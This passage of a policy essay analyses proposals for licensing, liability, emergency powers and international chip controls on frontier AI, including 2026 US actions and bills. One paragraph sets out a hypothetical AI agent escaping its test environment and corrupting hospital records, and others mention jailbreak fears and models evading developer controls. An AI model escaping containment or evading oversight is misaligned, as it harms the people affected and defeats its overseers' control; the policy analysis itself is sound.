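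Mowshowitz also thought the plan skipped the best arguments against regulation: governments tend to do it badly, and large companies learn to steer the agencies that oversee them. FAISA's flexibility makes the second problem worse. If an agency can move a threshold by rule, each decision could be worth billions of dollars to some company, and the companies with the most at stake would also have most of the expertise. A ban on new models above GPT-4's level could even have protected the labs that already had one. He still favoured a licensing regime because he considered the alternative worse. If dangerous models spread widely, the government would end up policing every device that could run one, which is far more intrusive than watching a few enormous training runs.

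Fixing the compute thresholds in statute would make them harder for lobbyists to change, but they would become outdated as algorithms improve. A legal limit may speed up that improvement, since labs that cannot use more compute have a strong incentive to use what they have more efficiently. This is the best argument for starting with thresholds that seem too low, because regulators rarely tighten a limit once an industry has grown up around it. Mowshowitz answers that his numbers were about as low as anyone could realistically get without much stronger evidence of danger.

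### Licensing in 2026

Allen told TIME in 2024 that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a threshold. It attached reporting and other duties to large runs instead, and he expected that to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock". So far he has been right about training, since no US law caps it. The government has gone much further on the release of models, after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, provided something like the shock he described.

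President Trump responded in June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of systems' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the design for having the same officials set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch their mistakes.

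The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration gave its approval in July. A legal commentary on Mondaq also predicted that participation would be nearly mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

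The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of this president, and its evidence covers two companies over about a month. But the sequence of events is hard to see as anything other than licensing, because OpenAI asked, waited and then released, as a licence holder does. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the government acted without public criteria or clear authority from Congress, and could approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's.

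Gladstone wanted Congress to settle the rules before anyone used this power. A statutory FAISA would have to follow published regulations, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The 2026 arrangement covers only release, so labs can still train whatever they like, whereas Gladstone's tiers were mainly meant to regulate training.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the example threshold for a ban. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and that the House referred it to two committees.

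Its tiers depend on a company's money instead of a model's compute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual independent audit.
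- Above $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending, the developer must retain an independent verification organisation, which can inspect its unredacted records at any time.

The government would license these verifiers, not the models. A developer could train and release a model without anyone's permission, and the government would step in only in an emergency. The bill is much easier on the labs than FAISA. Labs would hire the private organisations that inspect them, although the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules.

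The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats thresholds oddly. A new under secretary of commerce would review them at least every two years and set them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic progress into account, but could only raise them. If better algorithms made a 10²⁵ FLOP model dangerous, the under secretary would have to ask Congress to act. FAISA could lower the threshold without Congress, and algorithmic progress is the main reason to expect that it would need to.

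The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold at which Gladstone's example would have banned development. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a licence first. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

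#### Approval before release

Two bills in Congress would come closer to what Gladstone proposed. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

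The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than the Gladstone plan in some respects. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to file plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some employees at leading labs support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

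The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* depends on what a system can do. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also prohibits systems that show any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research.

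A definition like this doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve, but it may already cover products on the market. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to automate research and hack into computers, both listed traits. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with Reason's point, since most AI systems are not frontier models. The harder problem is that a lab can count the FLOP in a training run before it begins, but often can't tell whether a model will have a banned trait until it has built the model. If the model does have one, the lab would already have broken the law under this bill.

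## Enforcing the rules: liability, emergency powers and international controls

Licensing does little unless companies face consequences for ignoring their licences. LOE4 therefore also covers lawsuits, criminal penalties and emergency orders, while LOE5 deals with the labs and governments that American law can't reach.

### Liability and crimes

If a criminal downloads an open model and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital can sue the criminal, but according to the Gladstone AI Action Plan, it has no way to hold the model's developer responsible. The plan suggests that Congress decide who is liable for accidents and weaponization at every level of the AI supply chain, which could include cloud companies and chip sellers as well as labs.

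Developers would owe a civil duty of care to prevent inadvertent harm, stop their AI systems from breaking into other people's computer systems, protect the model weights, and maintain security against unauthorised use.

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the victim need only show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. "Duty of care" is a negligence term, but a duty to *prevent* harm is close to strict liability, because any harm suggests that the developer failed. Mowshowitz, in his 2024 commentary, read the proposal as strict liability combined with a ban on open weights. The ban follows because a developer that publishes its weights can't secure them against anyone. If Congress required only "reasonable measures" to prevent harm, careful developers would be much safer from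 lawsuits.

A developer could also enter Tier 3 voluntarily, accepting its safeguards in return for protection from strict liability. Mowshowitz thought this might replace very low compute thresholds, since developers would judge the danger of their own models and pay if they were wrong.

Liability works only if companies can pay for the damage they cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tier 3 safeguards cost $20 million and an accident would cause $2 billion in damage. A company that would have to pay in full should enter Tier 3 if it thinks the chance of an accident is above 1%. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it would stay out until the chance reached 20%. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge for more of the risk, but Mowshowitz noted that the plan doesn't mention it. Gladstone accepts that liability alone may not be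 enough.

Criminal penalties would apply to especially brazen or damaging violations. The conduct at issue includes:

- continuing after the government has given a direct order to stop;
- breaching "the conditions", presumably those of a licence;
- publishing the weights of a powerful model, if the authorities adopt the ban that Gladstone urges them to consider.

Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to make defying an order a felony, but found the wording about conditions too vague. Filing a report late and switching off security monitoring both breach a condition, but only the second should carry a risk of prison.

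### Emergency powers

A lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Gladstone's emergency powers would let the government act first, in escalating steps:

1. It suspends a company's licence.
2. It orders the company to halt particular capabilities and take precautions.
3. If the danger is wider, it imposes a general moratorium.
4. Companies can later sue for their economic losses if the order proves unjustified.

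In a hypothetical incident, an AI agent being tested by a licensed lab escapes its test environment, enters a hospital's network and corrupts patient records. FAISA suspends the licence that evening, so the lab has to stop running the model. FAISA then orders the lab to disconnect its test systems from the internet and preserve its logs. Two days later, engineers trace the escape to a flaw in containment software that four other labs also use, and FAISA halts all similar tests until the labs have fixed it.

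One of the four proves that it had already removed the flawed component. The halt cost it $5 million a day for ten days, so it sues the government for $50 million. The hospital sues the first lab for $40 million. Under strict liability, the hospital only needs to show that the agent did the damage. If the lab has Tier 3 protection, the hospital would presumably also have to prove that the containment was inadequate. An executive who restarted the model during the suspension would have committed a crime by defying an order, but nobody has done that.

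The compensation rule depends heavily on what "unjustified" means. Suppose officials order a halt whenever they see a 10% chance of a $10 billion disaster, and each halt costs $50 million. Ten halts would cost $500 million and prevent one disaster on average, which is well worth it. But if courts judged by hindsight, the government would lose nine of the ten cases and pay $450 million, and officials might hesitate the next time. It seems better for courts to ask whether the order was reasonable given what officials knew, although the lab that had already fixed the flaw might then get nothing.

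Mowshowitz disliked the "emergency powers" framing but wanted the government to be able to make a company stand down while people worked out what was wrong.

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models had this effect without any such statute. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone.

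Commerce didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that law, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to particular customers, but never one this broad.

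Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models by bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Commerce withdrew its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to future frontier models for testing (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Gladstone's scheme would have let the government act just as quickly, but Anthropic could have sued for its losses.

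### Anthropic's alternative: a court decides first

Anthropic has since proposed a much narrower power in a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the procedure. An independent evaluator, whom the lab may pay, assesses the lab and its models. If the evaluator finds an imminent danger, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce can then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

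To win, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In the hospital example, the $40 million in damage would be far below the $1 billion threshold, so Commerce would need to convince the judge that something much worse was about to happen. The lab could keep running the model in the meantime.

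The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

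Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt models is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and accepts that the legal threshold can't be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that workplace safety law already lets a judge issue a temporary order without notice to the company. He argues that mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should halt the model first and argue afterwards.

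Halting a dangerous model first and holding a hearing afterwards is close to Gladstone's position, and it fits the danger better than requiring the hearing first. Anthropic has good reason to fear arbitrary orders after June, but a prompt hearing after the halt would address much of that fear without leaving the model running.

It is unclear whether the draft would prevent another order like June's. According to Politico, the draft bars every other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model, but Cimino says it doesn't replace national security authorities or export controls.

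The draft is also narrower than what Anthropic asked for in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks, and that its four risk categories included AI-accelerated AI development. The October draft's grounds for blocking a model omit that category, though Hashim credits the draft with other provisions on automated research.

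Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* reports that three senators were close to proposing their own bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Among other things, the company objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

### Taking the rules abroad

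An American court can't stop a training run in another country. LOE5 would begin with diplomacy to build agreement about catastrophic AI risks. The US government would adopt an official position on these risks, its embassies would brief heads of state, and its ambassador to the United Nations would start work on creating an intergovernmental commission on frontier AI. Mowshowitz did not object to any of this but doubted it would achieve much.

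The plan's goal is a treaty that would apply the domestic safeguards, including the limits on training, in every member country. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would monitor and verify compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Separately, the United States and its allies would form the AI Supply Chain Control Regime (ASCCR) to limit the spread of advanced AI technology. They are well placed to do this because most of the countries that matter to the chip supply chain are US allies.

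#### How the chip controls would work

Gladstone concentrates on chips because it doesn't think anyone can control open models after release. TIME reports that it suggests granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that can detect their use in a large training run. Cloud companies would also have to report, since developers can rent chips without importing them.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 10,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the example limit for Tier 4, in about 29 days. A customer who rented all the chips from one cloud company would be easy to notice. Renting 2,000 from each of five companies would make the customer look much smaller to each of them, although training across separate sites is harder. The reports would therefore have to go to a single body that could connect the accounts, and the IAIA would need the same information from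 other countries.

Jeremie Harris told GZERO that on-chip controls offer new ways to verify compliance with treaties. They could also lead buyers to shop elsewhere, since a government that suspects that its imported chips send information to Washington may pay more for worse ones that don't. For that reason, the plan avoids deeper monitoring. It warns that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and cause the United States to lose its influence over the supply chain.

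### Would China join?

Mowshowitz's main objection to LOE5 was that it doesn't explain why China would sign a treaty limiting its AI development while the ASCCR denied it the hardware to catch up. If China stayed out, the United States would have to either keep its own strict limits while a rival passed it or abandon them. Mowshowitz thought the only way to avoid this choice was to cut off China's chip supply completely and hope it couldn't make good chips itself, which he considered hard.

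*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import advanced chips. This could give China a reason to join, provided that the United States was really willing to sell to it. The proposal differs in this way from a regime that keeps chips among allies, but it becomes less attractive to China as Chinese chips improve.

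The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In May 2025, according to Just Security, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. The White House's July 2025 plan, which CNAS (2025) annotated, recommends stronger enforcement of chip export controls and asks officials to explore features that verify a chip's location. Location checks would help catch smugglers, but they wouldn't show whether a chip is training a forbidden model.

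In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the H100's computing speed and more memory. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, an argument similar to Gladstone's own worry about foreign chip industries. But the United States gave up some bargaining power without getting an agreement on AI safeguards in return.

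China has publicly acknowledged the risks, which makes talks more plausible. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for international cooperation on AI safety. But China did not offer to accept inspectors in either document, and a government that fears superintelligence can still want to build it before others do.

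### Checking compliance

Gladstone admits that reliable verification is an unsolved problem. A United Nations (2025) brief, whose recommendations don't represent the organisation's official views, argues that checking compute is promising because few companies control the technology, so a verification system would need relatively few participants to cooperate.

Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme with two main parts: special-purpose verification hardware in countries' data centres, and a new data centre, inspected and trusted by both sides, where computers could check evidence without revealing secrets. The secrecy is needed because neither the US nor China would hand over its best model's weights to prove how it had trained them. The researchers think the scheme is workable, but both parts still have to be built, and an agreement covering AI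 in weapons and other mobile devices would face severe political obstacles.

Better algorithms would also make cheating harder to spot. After three threefold improvements, a developer could match the result of the 10²⁵ FLOP run in the same 29 days with 370 chips instead of 10,000. A few racks of servers in an ordinary building are much harder for inspectors to find than a huge data centre. Gladstone admits that compute controls may become impractical, and this therefore applies to the treaty too, although the controls would still slow the largest runs.

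*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends building a treaty around a compute threshold. Compute remains easier to measure than capability, and a treaty that works for only ten years could still be very valuable. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that the risks justify some preparation now despite the uncertainty. Verification hardware is a good candidate because governments couldn't obtain it immediately after signing a treaty.

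### The authors' later views

The Harris brothers' *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the United States could protect a national superintelligence project from spies and sabotage. It has chapters on data centres, chips, staff and control of the AI itself, and on who would own and fund the project. The Action Plan focused instead on licensing private labs and negotiating limits abroad. The brothers may still have favoured a treaty, because a country that agrees to limits also has to stop others from stealing its models.

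That June, Mark Beall testified to a House committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States might need a treaty to steer competition away from mutual destruction (Beall, 2025). He still wanted America to beat China commercially and militarily, and to spread its AI technology among allies before they had to choose China's. But he also supported narrow talks with Beijing on superintelligence, and thought a deal might be possible if the two countries could verify it.
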